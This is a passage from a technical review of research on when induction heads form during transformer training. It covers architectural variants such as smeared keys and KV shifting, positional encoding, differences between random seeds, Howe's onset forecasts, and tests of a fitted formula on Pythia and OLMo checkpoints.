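This condition doesn't fully explain why real one-layer models fail. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens. Assuming 16-bit numbers, $hmp$ is about 147,000, so the bound as stated doesn't rule out a brute-force solution, though training evidently doesn't produce one.

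### What two layers can represent

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for Markov chains of any order $k$, in which the next state depends on the last $k$ states. The model has to find earlier places where those $k$ states occurred in the same order and average what followed. Earlier constructions used either a third layer or $k$ heads.

The first layer in the new construction averages the preceding $k$ tokens, with weights that triple at each step back so that the average preserves their order. The MLP then builds a similar average that includes the current token. For $k=2$, with $x_n$ as the vector for the token at position $n$, these are

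$$v_n=\tfrac14 x_{n-1}+\tfrac34 x_{n-2} \qquad u_n=\tfrac14 x_n+\tfrac34 x_{n-1}$$

The second layer compares $u$ at the current position with $v$ at every earlier position. The two are equal exactly at those earlier positions whose two preceding tokens match the last two tokens of the sequence. For $S$ states, the construction needs an embedding dimension of $6S+3$.

A construction like this shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In one experiment, a trained two-layer model learned similar attention patterns for chains of order three. The accompanying proof about gradient descent covers only chains of order one, in a simplified model whose MLP is already ideal. It also treats training as two stages, with the positional scores trained before the matching strength, so it can't be used to predict when the circuit forms in ordinary training. Training may not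 find the circuit even when the network can represent it. In Reddy's task with eight labels, only two of six runs found it.

### The smeared-key experiment

Olsson and colleagues tested the role of the previous-token step by building part of it into the attention heads. In their "smeared key" models, each head $h$ has one extra trainable number, $\alpha^h$, which blends every key with the one before it:

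$$k^h_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k^h_{j-1}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the blend weight between 0 and 1, and the first token's key is unchanged. When $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is close to 1, the head behaves like an ordinary one. When it is close to 0, the key at each later position mostly encodes the preceding token. In A B C A, the key at position 2 then encodes A while the value there still encodes B, so a single head can match the second A to position 2 and copy B.

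With smeared keys, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than ordinary two-layer models. The main text mentions "two-layer and larger models", but the technical details list smeared-key models with only one and two layers. Olsson and colleagues plot the shift but don't give its size in updates.

The smeared-key experiment is the most direct causal evidence that the wait for a previous-token head helps determine when induction heads form. The smeared-key models trained on real text, with the same proportions and training setup as the ordinary small models, so a burst of useful examples or the end of warm-up would have affected both kinds at the same point. The only difference was that the smeared-key models didn't have to build a previous-token head and learn to read its output, and their in-context learning came sooner.

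Smeared keys let a one-layer model match on the preceding token, which was enough for it to gain in-context learning even though it had no second attention layer to combine with the first. This result is also evidence against the suggestion that the transition happens when models learn to combine layers in general.

Smearing removes the need to attend to the previous token, write its identity into the residual stream and read it from there, so the experiment doesn't show how much each part of that step contributes to the delay. In the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, supplying the attention pattern alone hardly helped, so the writing and reading may account for much of it. The model still has to learn matching and copying, so smearing should make induction heads form sooner but not immediately.

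Each model was trained only once, and smeared keys could also help a model use pairs of tokens in other ways. Olsson and colleagues caution against strong conclusions about large models.

### Shifting both keys and values

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, applied a similar change to keys and values separately:

$$\hat K_j=\alpha_1K_j+\alpha_2K_{j-1} \qquad \hat V_j=\beta_1V_j+\beta_2V_{j-1}$$

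This amounts to a short convolution over two positions, with four learned weights per head. Before training, $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, with $\alpha_2 = 1 - \alpha_1$ and $\beta_2 = 1 - \beta_1$, so on average half of each key comes from the previous token.

They trained models on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which a repeated token was always followed by the same token as before. An ordinary one-layer model performed poorly. An ordinary two-layer model and a one-layer model with shifting both learned the task perfectly, but the one with shifting learned much faster, despite having half as many parameters.

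Shifting also helped when the vectors were very short. With eight dimensions, the ordinary two-layer model learned poorly and the shifted one-layer model did better. Xu and colleagues expected this, because an ordinary model has to store the identities of both the previous and current tokens in the same vector.

*Phase Space Attention* (Maitra, Sood and colleagues, 2026) adds to each query and key a multiple $\gamma$ of its change since the previous token. Their theory gives a critical value of $\gamma$ above which a single layer can pick out the right position. This "phase transition" is different from the onset of induction heads during training. Because $\gamma$ is chosen before training, the threshold separates different models and doesn't predict when a given model will change.

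In twelve-layer models with 91 million parameters, induction formed in all three runs with $\gamma=0.80$, after an average of 717 updates. With $\gamma=0$, it formed in only two of three runs and took 2,700 updates. But on a different induction task with much smaller models, $\gamma=0$ was best at every depth tested.

One control experiment supports the basic account of the circuit. Changing only the keys gave an accuracy of 0.949 on single-layer induction, compared with 0.811 for changing both keys and queries. Changing only the queries left accuracy below chance, as expected if the missing information has to be in the key.

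### More than two layers

Few experiments vary depth above two layers while keeping other settings fixed, and those that do mostly report whether the circuit forms, with little information about when. In the clearest comparison of speed, Xu and colleagues found that an ordinary four-layer model learned induction no faster than a two-layer one.

In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) trained models with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers on a task made of random vectors. The last vector is correlated with one earlier vector, and the model must output a fixed linear function of the vector right after that earlier one. The one-layer model never solved the task, although some of its attention scores rose. All the deeper models formed both a previous-token head and an induction head as the loss dropped.

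Gonon and colleagues call the behaviour similar across these depths but don't list onset times. Their setup would also make a modest effect of depth hard to see, because in their standard two-layer run the heads formed between updates 120 and 200, while the learning rate was still rising towards its peak at update 200. The heads formed later and more gradually when the task was harder, with weaker correlations or longer contexts relative to the vectors' dimension.

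The small language models of Olsson and colleagues had the same width and 12 heads per layer at every depth. A two-layer model has 144 ways to pair a head in one layer with a head in a later one, and a six-layer model has 2,160. If the number of possible pairs strongly affected when induction heads form, the six-layer models should have formed them much earlier. But Olsson and colleagues give one approximate range, 1 to 3 billion tokens, for all the small models, though that range is wide enough to hide a moderate effect.

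Adding layers changes where induction heads form. In the small models without MLPs, they formed in the last layer, but in those with MLPs and five or six layers, more of them formed in the second-to-last. In the 24-layer and 40-layer models, most were in the first half of the network. The circuit still needs only two sequential steps, so a deeper model doesn't have to build a longer chain before it can start copying.

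In the regression by Aoyama and colleagues, the parameter-count term was not significant. Parameter count combines depth with width, so this result doesn't settle whether depth affects when induction heads form. A proper test would vary only depth, with batch size and context length fixed.

Some training methods add layers partway through. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tracks the average prefix-matching score of the top 2% of heads in such models. Early additions disrupted prefix matching, but it recovered quickly. Most of the strongest induction heads at the end of training came from copying heads that had formed early and training them further, so a layer added by copying can start with the circuit already in place. In one method that grows the model in blocks of four layers, strong heads recur at the same position in layers that are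 a multiple of four apart.

### Positional encoding

A head needs positional information to find the previous token, and the way a model encodes position affects how easily it learns to do this. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) compared learned absolute positions, which give each position its own trainable vector, with rotary embeddings. The models had two attention layers with four heads each and no MLPs. Each sequence used a new random rule for which token follows which, and the next token matched the rule 90% of the time.

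Li also trained models with penalties on particular ways of computing attention. A head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^{\top}Mx_j$, where the matrix $M$ combines the query and key weights. One penalty forced $M$ to be symmetric. Another suppressed the part of the rotary score that distinguishes forwards from backwards. The results are averages over five seeds, and the last two onsets are calculated from the reported ratios:

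| Positional encoding | Constraint | Onset in updates | Relative to no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | None | 600 | 1 |
| Learned absolute | Symmetric $M$ | 1,740 | 2.9 |
| Rotary | None | 940 | 1 |
| Rotary | Symmetric $M$ | about 1,560 | 1.7 |
| Rotary | Directional part suppressed | about 1,300 | 1.4 |

Without constraints, rotary models took just over one and a half times as long to form induction heads as models with absolute positions. All five runs with absolute positions had exactly the same onset, probably because Li measured at intervals. The figures are consistent with a check every 100 updates.

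With absolute positions, a head can learn to match each position's vector to the one before it. A symmetric $M$ can't represent this one-way relation, so the model must instead favour nearby positions in both directions and rely on the causal mask to exclude later ones. That solution works equally well in the end but takes almost three times as long to learn. With rotary embeddings, the rotation can distinguish forwards from backwards, so a head can still prefer the previous token when $M$ is symmetric.

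The constraints changed only how long the circuit took to form; none prevented it from forming or reduced its final performance. The ranking of the two encodings may not hold for language models, because learned absolute positions require a separate match for every pair of neighbouring positions, and a long context has many more pairs.

Most other studies of the onset reveal little about the effect of positional encoding. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) points out that earlier work on how induction heads emerge neglected rotary embeddings. The encoding can also determine which version of the circuit is possible. The alternative circuit in GPT-2, which passes on the position of an earlier copy of the token, needs positional information in the residual stream. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained don't put it there, so they can't use that version.

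### Number of heads and starting weights

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the loss dropped earlier in models with more heads, perhaps partly because each extra head is another chance of a good initialization. Xu and colleagues make this argument for their shifted attention, where the best head for induction has $\alpha_1=0$ and $\beta_1=1$.

We can estimate the effect from their random starting values. If a head counts as close when each of these numbers is within 0.25 of its ideal value, any one head has a 1 in 16 chance of starting close. At least one head starts close in 23% of layers with four heads and in 87% of layers with 32. Ordinary heads can't start close in this way, so extra heads could help them less.

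Li reports from a companion study that starting weights designed for a particular solution can also make the circuit form earlier. The study also tried steering models with absolute positions towards the symmetric solution without penalising the alternatives. This delayed the circuit by a factor of only 1.3, compared with 2.9 when a penalty ruled out the usual solution.

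## Differences between random seeds and forecasts for single runs

Two training runs with identical settings can differ in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and usually the order of the training data. A formula based on the settings predicts the same onset for every seed. Forecasting when induction heads will form in a particular run therefore requires measurements taken during that run, and is only worthwhile if the onset differs noticeably between runs.

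### How far the seed moves the onset

Aoyama and colleagues trained models with three seeds in each of six settings and report the standard deviation of the onset in log10 updates. A standard deviation of 0.03 corresponds to a factor of $10^{0.03}\approx 1.07$, or about 7%. The last three columns are calculated from their figures:

| Batch size | Context length | Standard deviation (log10) | As a percentage | In updates | Updates between checkpoints near the onset |
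|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 0.060 | 15% | 3,000 | 9,800 |
| 16 | 256 | 0.064 | 16% | 1,100 | 2,400 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 0.029 | 7% | 220 | 610 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 0.008 | 2% | 50 | 310 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 0.023 | 5% | 50 | 760 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 0.034 | 8% | 65 | 190 |

Changing the seed moves the onset by roughly 2% to 16%, whereas changing the batch size or context length can move it several-fold. The individual percentages are very uncertain because, with three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured value. In every setting, the measured spread is also less than half the distance between checkpoints, so the curve fitting could easily hide or create differences of this size. The smaller spread at longer contexts may therefore not be a real effect.

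Differences between seeds do not seem to explain the fitted formula's errors. The formula's two worst predictions in these settings are off by 34% and 39%, while the three seeds there differ by only a few per cent.

The spread between seeds may be so small because the data determine most of the wait before induction heads form, and the starting weights have a smaller effect. In the minimal models of induction heads, the output weights can grow from zero at a rate set by the data, and real networks may behave similarly. The toy model with three interacting numbers is more sensitive to its starting values, since halving them doubles the wait.

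The starting weights still seem to matter more than the order of the data. Singh and colleagues repeated their item-label experiments with five sets of starting weights and found that changing the data order as well made little or no difference. They don't report how much the onset varied, but one of their results suggests that the variation can offset the delay in the loss drop that more labels normally cause. With some starting weights, a network learned the task with 15 labels as quickly as with 10.

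This is too little evidence to tell whether onsets vary more in item-label tasks than in language modelling. But the toy studies show that near a threshold the seed can determine whether induction heads form at all, as in Reddy's task with eight labels and Gibson and colleagues' task with 94 Markov chains.

Similar splits occur in other tasks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes transformers trained on addition and tested on numbers longer than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into a group that did well and a group that did badly. An average over seeds is misleading in such cases because few runs are close to it.

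### Fifty runs of the Pythia models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public collection of language models that differ only in their seed. It contains ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The seed changes both the starting weights and the packing of documents into training sequences. Van der Wal and colleagues did not measure induction heads and left circuit formation to later work.

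The closest measurement is of the previous-token head, the other half of the circuit. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied nine seeds at each of four model sizes, tracking the head in each model that attended most to the previous token in a set of English stories. This attention emerged at around 1,000 updates, and the curves for models of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. The heads formed at consistent times but in different layers.

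Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured in-context learning in five seeds at each of the five model sizes in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. Their score is how much better the model predicts the 500th token with the previous 400 tokens as context than with only the previous 50. The score rose at around 2,000 updates.

Fehlauer and colleagues also directly compared the predictions of models trained from different seeds. Up to about update 256, the models learned overall token frequencies and their predictions became more alike. From then until about update 2,000, they began to use context and their predictions diverged. After that, the predictions of the larger models slowly became more alike again. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help to stabilise training, but their only evidence is that the two changes happen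 at about the same time.

None of this shows that the onsets are nearly identical. The public checkpoints jump from update 512 to 1,000 and then to 2,000. If ten runs had onsets ranging from 1,200 to 1,800 updates, the latest would take 50% longer than the earliest, but all ten would fall between the same two checkpoints. A correlation of 0.99 doesn't rule out such differences either, because curves that stay flat, climb and level off are highly correlated even when one climbs somewhat later.

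A different measure makes the differences look much larger. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested all ten seeds at each size on single prompts. They dated each ability by the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's top prediction. Even small models learned early to complete "attention" after an earlier occurrence of the word. Models learned to copy the last token of a repeated string at widely varying times, and some small models still failed to do so at the end of training.

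Baherwani and colleagues tested what had changed by imposing attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint on the checkpoint before it. Imposing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoints mainly lacked the right attention patterns. But top-ranked predictions change later than the heads do, and the timing varied between prompts within the same model. The results therefore show that the seed can strongly affect when a model starts to copy a particular string correctly, which may be long after induction heads begin to form.

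### Thirty runs with frequent measurements

Properly measuring how much the timing of induction head formation varies between seeds requires training many models at one setting and testing them often. Howe (2026) did this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* with 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seed. The models learned an artificial language in which each token influences the next and parts of a sequence recur. The distance between repeats varied so that the models could not solve the task by looking back a fixed number of positions, as they could in an earlier design.

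Howe defines the onset by behaviour, as the point when the model's advantage from copying, measured on repeated random sequences, reaches 2 nats in two consecutive tests. This comes later than the first knot used by Aoyama and colleagues, because the model must already copy fairly well to meet Howe's threshold.

By this criterion, the onsets ranged from 5,650 to 7,400 updates. The latest was 1.31 times the earliest, just above the minimum ratio of 1.3 that Howe had set in advance. If the onsets are roughly normally distributed, this spread among 30 runs implies a standard deviation of about 7% of the mean, within the range that Aoyama and colleagues found on web text.

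The previous-token pattern becomes visible before the induction head's own attention does, so Howe used it as an alarm. The alarm goes off when the best previous-token score in the first layer reaches 0.10. For comparison, Howe also tried the training loss, with the threshold that worked best in hindsight, and the gradual improvement in copying before the jump:

| Signal | Rank correlation with the onset | Median warning |
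|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 updates |
| Training loss falls to 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 updates |
| Early gradual improvement in copying | −0.03 | not useful |

The previous-token score and the loss rank the 30 runs equally well, but only the previous-token score gives useful warning. The loss reaches its threshold when copying is already starting to work, and in at least one run it did so 25 updates after the onset. Howe had planned to compare the signals by rank correlation alone, and concludes that this was a mistake because a signal can score well by detecting the change as it happens.

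The previous-token alarm came 825 to 1,125 updates before the onset in every run. This warning time varied by only 300 updates, while the onsets varied by 1,750. Most of the difference between fast and slow runs had built up before the alarm, so a late alarm identifies a slow run but not the cause of the delay.

### Interval forecasts

Howe turned the alarm into a forecast with a method called split conformal prediction. The first 15 runs serve for calibration. The forecast for each is the alarm time plus 975 updates, and the errors of these forecasts determine how wide the interval must be. With 15 calibration runs, a 90% interval has to be as wide as the largest error. The resulting interval is

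$$[\,t_{\text{alarm}}+825,\; t_{\text{alarm}}+1125\,]$$

This interval contained the onset in all 15 remaining runs. Howe then fixed the rule, published it and applied it to new runs in two blind tests:

| Test | Change from the original setting | Onsets inside the interval | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | None | 15 of 15 | 975 updates |
| First blind test | Wider model (320 dimensions instead of 256), less repetition | 10 of 10 | about 1,010 updates |
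| Second blind test | New language with different token-pair statistics | 9 of 10 | about 990 updates |

These results are good, but the samples are small. A method that is right only 82% of the time would get 15 out of 15 cases right about once in 20 attempts.

The forecast's usefulness depends on what one could predict without it. Onsets in the 30 runs all fell between 5,650 and 7,400 updates, so that interval could serve as a forecast in the same setting before a new run starts. The alarm narrows the interval from 1,750 updates to 300, but only after about five sixths of the wait for onset has passed.

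### Runs in which induction cannot form

An alarm that goes off in every run would be useless even if it were well timed, so Howe trained models that could not develop induction heads and checked whether the alarm went off. Ten of them were trained on the same language without any repetition, so copying had no benefit. Another five had only one layer.

The alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs. In the models trained without repetition, the previous-token score never exceeded 0.061. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form there anyway and cause false alarms. They didn't form because the next token in this language depends only on the current one, so attending to the previous token doesn't improve prediction.

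In ordinary text, by contrast, the last two tokens together usually predict the next one better than the last token alone, so a previous-token head can be useful without an induction head. Howe built a second language with this property and again trained ten models that could not learn induction. The simple alarm went off falsely in all ten, between updates 650 and 4,400.

Requiring both the previous-token score and the early improvement in copying to be high in the same test solved the problem. The improvement in copying was also unreliable alone, with temporary false alarms in two of ten runs, but the combined alarm gave none in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where induction could form, the combined alarm ranked the onsets perfectly, with a median warning of 1,900 updates. An alarm based on the first rise in the induction score also gave no false alarms and ranked the runs almost as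 well, but its median warning was only 550 updates.

The appropriate alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs across both languages. The usual 95% upper bound on the true false-alarm rate is still about 9%. The second language covers only one way previous-token heads can be useful, and Howe has not tested others.

Real text probably resembles the second language more than the first, so in language models a previous-token head alone would be weak evidence that induction is about to appear. Forecasting would need a combined signal, and researchers would have to test it on real text with models in which they had blocked induction.

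### Warning time in proportion to the wait

A fixed delay of 975 updates between alarm and onset worked in both blind tests, but it failed when Howe changed how fast the models learned. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long, so an interval fixed in updates would have ended far too early.

The ratio between the alarm time and the onset was more stable. Across 80 runs, which covered both languages and all the settings tried so far, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to onset. Half of the runs fell between 82.5% and 86.5%, and the extremes were 73.9% and 89.8%. For the second language, these figures use the combined alarm. The rule can be written as

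$$t_{\text{onset}}\approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

Howe noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and so tested it on new runs. The published forecast was an onset between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm time. In five runs at a new learning rate, the actual ratios were between 1.16 and 1.23.

The proportional rule works in more settings than the fixed delay but is much less precise. If the alarm comes at update 5,200, the predicted interval runs from about 5,770 to 7,070, a width of 1,300 updates. The fixed rule's interval is 300 updates wide, and the original 30 onsets span 1,750. In a familiar setting, the proportional interval therefore adds little to the onset times of earlier runs. It is more useful when a new learning rate or batch size has changed the timescale and no earlier runs are available.

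Part of this pattern is expected from the minimal models. Under plain gradient descent, a lower learning rate slows every stage of training by the same factor, so each milestone keeps its relative position. The ratio should change if some part of training does not slow with the rest, such as a warm-up with a fixed number of updates.

The batch-size result is harder to explain. With the ratio held fixed, halving the batch size also delayed the onset by a factor of about 2.3, while the formula fitted to web text predicts only 1.3. Even if the onset depended only on the total number of tokens seen, the factor would be 2. The two studies differ in their data, model and definition of onset, and any of these may explain the conflict, but the conflict is still a reason not to combine their rules.

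The 84% figure also depends on the alarm threshold and the definition of onset. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm earlier, and a stricter definition would place onset later, so either would reduce the percentage. Howe has no firm explanation for why the percentage is stable, but hypothesizes that different parts of the model compete for the gradient.

Howe's paper also includes 466 runs on grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. There, thresholds fitted in one domain did not work in the other. It is therefore risky to apply the 0.10 threshold or the 84% figure to other models without new calibration runs. Developers of very large models usually lack such runs because they train only one model at a given setting.

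So far the forecasts come from one author, Howe, and cover small models trained on artificial languages. Howe committed each blind forecast to a public code repository before the runs, but did not register it with a third party, and reports the predictions that failed. All the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card, so other researchers could repeat them cheaply.

A much earlier forecast would need a signal measured during the plateau. One candidate, based on the minimal models, is the slow growth of the matching weights while attention still looks uniform. If that growth already differed between seeds, measuring it might identify the slow runs well before a previous-token head is visible.

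## Model size and tests on public language models

Many of the experiments behind these formulas and forecasts used two-layer models, and the largest model that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves had 350 million parameters. Training larger models repeatedly costs too much, but some developers publish checkpoints from their own runs. Researchers can use these checkpoints to test whether model size changes when induction heads form, and whether a formula fitted mostly to small models also works for runs that were not used to fit it.

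### Pythia models from 70 million parameters upwards

The Pythia models differ in size, but all use the same batch size (1,024 sequences) and context length (2,048 tokens), which gives about 2.1 million tokens per update.

Howe measured five of the public models, with 70, 160 or 410 million parameters, some trained on the full corpus and some on a version without duplicate documents. All five changed between the same two public checkpoints, update 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and update 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). Over that interval, the induction score rose from 0.019 to 0.93, and the amount by which copying improved predictions on repeated random sequences rose from 0.02 to 9.7 nats.

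The 1-billion-parameter model changed in the same window as the smaller ones. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* dates its induction heads later, to about 6 billion tokens, but the checkpoints used for that date skip from update 512 to update 3,000. In a separate measurement at update 1,000, one head already gave the correct token 125 times as much attention as a typical other token, well above the paper's threshold of 50. At update 512, the eventual strongest head had a ratio of only 3.9.

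Li cites Tigges and colleagues (2024), who tracked circuits across the Pythia checkpoints and also found that induction appears at about 2 billion tokens.

The agreement is only approximate, because the end of the window is almost twice as late as its start. If the onset changed as a power of model size, each tenfold increase in size between 70 million and 1 billion parameters could make it almost 80% later, or over 40% earlier, without moving it outside the window. The regression by Aoyama and colleagues gives a narrower range, partly because it includes their own models, which have more frequent checkpoints.

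That regression can't fully separate model size from batch size, because every model in it above 410 million parameters is a Pythia model, and all the Pythia models were trained with the largest batch size. If the formula predicts onsets that are too early for large batches, the large models will form the heads later than predicted, and the regression may attribute some of that delay to size. This could hide a slight tendency for larger models to form the heads sooner. A strong effect of size is still unlikely, since it would also show up when comparing the Pythia models with one another.

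*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examines how the overall behaviour of models changes during training, rather than particular heads or skills. It found consistent phases in models of different sizes and designs. This makes it more believable that induction heads start forming at the same point in training regardless of model size, but it doesn't show when they form.

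### The formula's prediction for Pythia

With the batch size and context length of the Pythia models, the formula fitted by Aoyama and colleagues gives

$$\ln U=13.263-0.3689\ln 1024-0.6155\ln 2048=6.01$$

This is about 410 updates, or 0.86 billion tokens. The formula is supposed to predict when the induction score starts to rise, but Howe found that the score was still close to zero at update 512. The rise must have begun between about 512 and 1,000 updates, so the prediction is too early by a factor of 1.25 to 2.4.

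Six Pythia models were included in the fit, so this is not an independent test. If anything, that makes the error more informative. A formula that predicts that induction heads form too early, even for data used to fit it, probably has the wrong functional form, as the batch-size experiments had already suggested.

The alternative curve for batch size, which levels off at about 740 updates, does better here. It predicts about 780 updates for a batch of 1,024 and a context length of 1,024. Doubling the context length reduced the number of updates by about 11% in the small models, so the prediction for a context length of 2,048 is roughly 700. This is inside the observed window, although the window is wide enough that a prediction could easily fall within it.

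### OLMo as an outside test

Aoyama and colleagues excluded the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) from the fit because the earliest checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, seemed likely to come after the transition. Howe's measurements suggest that this checkpoint came before the transition.

In OLMo-1, copying improved predictions by 0.71 nats at 8 billion training tokens and had passed Howe's threshold of 2 nats by 12 billion. In OLMo-2, copying was absent at 1 billion tokens (−0.14 nats) and present at the next checkpoint tested, at 21 billion.

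The formula requires the training settings. Howe says only that the public models had at most a billion parameters, but the OLMo-1 checkpoints are consistent with those of the original OLMo 1B, which were saved every 1,000 updates, or about 4 billion tokens. AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B* gives a context length of 2,048 tokens, so each update contained roughly 2,048 sequences.

For OLMo-2, AI2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* lists a checkpoint with 21 billion tokens at update 10,000, which means about 2.1 million tokens per update. With the context length of 4,096 in AI2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, that is about 512 sequences. The predictions below are calculated from these settings:

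| Model | Batch size | Context length | Predicted onset | Copying appears | Observed time divided by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million to 1 billion parameters | 1,024 | 2,048 | 410 updates, 0.86 billion tokens | 512 to 1,000 updates | 1.25 to 2.4 |
| OLMo-1 | about 2,048 | 2,048 | 320 updates, 1.3 billion tokens | 2,000 to 3,000 updates | 6 to 9.5 |
| OLMo-2 | about 512 | 4,096 | 340 updates, 0.72 billion tokens | about 480 to 10,000 updates | 1.4 to 29 |

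For OLMo-1, the formula is wrong by a factor of at least six, far more than its errors on the small models or the differences between seeds. If Howe used the later July 2024 version, which had smaller batches and a longer context, the error would be larger, with the observed time 12 to 17 times the predicted one.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* examined that July 2024 version but gives conflicting dates for when induction first appeared. The text puts it at about 10 billion tokens, but a table of how quickly the final heads appear has one of the three in place at 2 billion. The table's early dates look doubtful, because it also dates one of Pythia's final heads to 0.5 billion tokens, long before any Pythia head passes the threshold according to the rest of the paper. The formula would be wrong by a factor of about 15 if induction first appeared at 10 billion tokens, and by a factor of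 less than three if it appeared at 2 billion.

The OLMo-2 result hardly tests the formula, because the gap between checkpoints is so wide that the formula's error could be anywhere from small to enormous. AI2 has since retrained the 1-billion-parameter model from the same starting weights, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 updates for the first 37,000. The rerun is not identical to the original, but it would allow a better test by reducing the gap from 20 billion tokens to about 2 billion.

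Those checkpoints could also test Howe's forecasting rule. OLMo-2's previous-token score had reached 0.22 at 1 billion tokens, above the alarm threshold of 0.10. If the rule from the 30 small models and later runs applies to real text, copying should appear by about 1.4 billion tokens. The first new checkpoint after the start is at 2.1 billion, so if the model still couldn't copy there, that would be strong evidence against the rule.

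### Why OLMo-1 might be so late

The gap between checkpoints leaves the point at which induction heads formed in OLMo-1 uncertain by a factor of 1.5. Even the earliest point in that range is six times the prediction, so the gap does not explain the mismatch.

Part of the difference comes from how the event is defined. The formula predicts when prefix matching first rises, and a run reaches Howe's threshold later than that. OLMo-1 already had an improvement of 0.71 nats at 8 billion tokens, so the rise had started by then. But in the Pythia models, the entire change happens between one checkpoint and another with twice as many training tokens. If OLMo-1 changed as quickly, the definition could explain at most a factor of about two.

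The shape of the formula probably explains another part of the error. For OLMo-1's settings, the curve that levels off gives about 680 updates instead of 320, which is still off by a factor of 3 to 4.5.

Differences in how much the training text repeats don't explain the discrepancy. OLMo-1 trained on Dolma, which has more frequent and more reliable repetition than CC-100, the corpus used to train most of the models in the fit. By those two measures, OLMo-1 should have formed induction heads slightly sooner, if anything. Some other property of the text could still matter.

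That leaves warm-up as the most promising candidate. In the small models, it lasted only about 19 updates with a batch of 512. AI2 reports a warm-up of 5,000 updates for the original 7-billion-parameter OLMo, but the model card has no figure for the 1-billion-parameter model. If both had the same warm-up and the learning rate rose evenly, OLMo-1 would have been at 40% of its peak rate at update 2,000 and 60% at update 3,000.

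Weighting each update by its learning rate, as for the small models, makes 2,000 to 3,000 updates equivalent to 400 to 900 at the full rate. This change alone would reduce the prediction's error to a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. But if the warm-up lasted 2,000 updates, the error would still be a factor of three to six. The weighting is also crude, particularly for Adam.

If model size matters as little as it seems to, an experiment on a small model could show whether a long warm-up explains the late onset in OLMo-1. One could train the model on Dolma with OLMo-1's batch size and context length, once with a short warm-up and once with a long one. If the long warm-up moves the onset from several hundred updates to a few thousand, the formula needs the learning-rate schedule as a variable. If both onsets are early, the cause must be something else about OLMo-1.

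### Signs before the onset

In the public models, as in the small ones, previous-token attention appears before induction. At update 512, when the Pythia models showed no induction, their previous-token score was already 0.37, about ten times its starting level. OLMo-1 scored 0.43 while its copying was still weak, and OLMo-2 scored 0.22 while copying was absent. Howe set the thresholds before testing the two OLMo models.

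This order makes a previous-token head a possible warning sign in real training runs, but the public checkpoints can't show how much warning it gives. In the Pythia models, the score crossed its threshold one to eight checkpoints early. Most of the checkpoints are at doubling intervals, so that range is too wide for a useful forecast.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* found a change that comes earlier still. It measures how varied a head's outputs are across 2,000 test sequences, by taking the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix of outputs:

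$$\text{PR}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big) \qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

This participation ratio is 1 if all the outputs lie along a single direction, and $k$ if they vary equally in $k$ directions. For the head that later became the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, the ratio rose from 2.6 at update 64 to 27 at update 256. At update 256, the head still gave the correct token less attention than it gave an average token.

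The paper describes this as a twelvefold lead in tokens, but its own measurement shows that induction is already strong at update 1,000, which reduces the lead to about fourfold. The ratio also rises in heads that go on to do other things, so it shows that a head is becoming specialised but not what it will do. Combined with a previous-token score, it might help make the early forecast that the small-model experiments could not provide.

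Li examined 22 checkpoints of each of two Pythia models, looking for an early sign in the weights that previous-token heads would form. In models with rotary embeddings, the strongest previous-token heads have an unusual pattern in the matrix that combines query and key weights. This pattern emerged at the same time as the heads' behaviour, so it can't be used to predict that behaviour in advance.

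### Which heads remain

A model can keep its ability to copy while the heads that do the copying change. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tracked this in Pythia 1B, the July 2024 OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. At each checkpoint, the paper counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct token at least 50 times as much attention as a typical other token.

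By this count, the circuit reached its final size of three to six heads within about the first 2% of training in all three models. It did so by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. These figures are upper limits on when the circuit formed. The Pythia figure depends on which checkpoints were chosen, and OLMoE has no public checkpoint before 20 billion tokens.

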